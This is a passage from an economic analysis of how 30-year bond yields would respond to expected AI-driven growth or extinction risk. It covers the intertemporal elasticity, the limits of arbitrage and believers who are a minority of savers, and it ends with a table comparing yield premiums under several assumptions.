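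The objection is weaker for moderate acceleration, because winnings keep most of their value, but traders may have to wait too long for the market to correct. Suppose investors ignore AI, and the 30-year yield is therefore 1.45 points too low, as it would be at ψ = 0.5 with a 3% yearly chance of arrival. If a trader thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the market will notice, the expected gain from betting on higher yields is 0.145 points of yield a year. Monthly changes since 2023 imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 points over a year, so the expected gain is about a third of the standard deviation, a slightly lower ratio than shares have historically offered. At ψ = 2 the yield is only 0.47 points too low, and the expected gain is a tenth of the standard deviation. Few funds would make such a bet, and those that did might lose their investors before the market corrected, which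 is the difficulty Halperin concedes.

The elasticity also affects how far one can trust the market. When ψ is high and growth accelerates moderately, yields should move only a little, so traders have little reason to correct yields that fail to move.

Believers who do trade have a limited effect on yields unless they are rich. At ψ = 1, if everyone can trade freely, a bond's price is the average of the prices each group of investors would set alone, weighted by the group's spending. Suppose a tenth of savers' spending belongs to people who expect extinction with a median wait of ten years, and everyone else ignores AI. The 30-year yield would then be 0.3 percentage points higher than if everyone ignored AI, compared with 6.9 points higher if all investors expected extinction on that timeline. An analyst who assumed that all investors agreed would infer a median wait of more than 200 years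 from the 0.3-point premium.

Defenders of efficient markets can answer that, in other markets, a few well-informed funds often correct prices on their own. That works best when the funds can borrow heavily and the truth comes out quickly, as with a company's quarterly earnings. Funds that bet on a 30-year bond have no set date when the truth will come out and no safe way to hold the position while they wait, though anyone who persuades other investors can speed up the correction.

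### How these effects compare with the elasticity

The last table compares the effects of the main alternatives with the effect of changing ψ. It gives the premium on a 30-year bond, in percentage points, for a 3% yearly chance of arrival. All rows use standard utility, and ψ is 1 unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | Growth rises to 5% | Growth rises to 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone expects AI and shares the gains | 0.86 | 2.62 |
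| The same, with ψ = 0.5 | 1.45 | 2.82 |
| The same, with ψ = 2 | 0.47 | 2.22 |
| Half of the extra growth comes from new goods | 0.47 | 2.22 |
| Even odds that bondholders' own growth stops | −0.05 | 0.52 |
| A tenth of savers, by spending, expect AI | 0.08 | 0.19 |

For explosive growth, moving ψ from 0.5 to 2 changes the premium by 0.6 points, while a 50% chance of missing out lowers it by 2.1 points and widespread inattention lowers it by 2.4. These other assumptions therefore matter most in the case where the elasticity hardly matters. For moderate acceleration, moving ψ across the same range changes the premium by about one point, and the assumptions in the last two rows each lower it by 0.8 to 0.9.

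Of these problems, only the one in the last row affects the extinction premium. New goods, the distribution of income and the desire to keep up with neighbors do not change the value of a bond to someone who is dead, so the premium stays at h. If savers who account for a tenth of spending put the yearly chance of extinction at 3% and the rest put it at zero, the 30-year yield would be 0.2 points higher, compared with 3 points if all savers put it at 3%.
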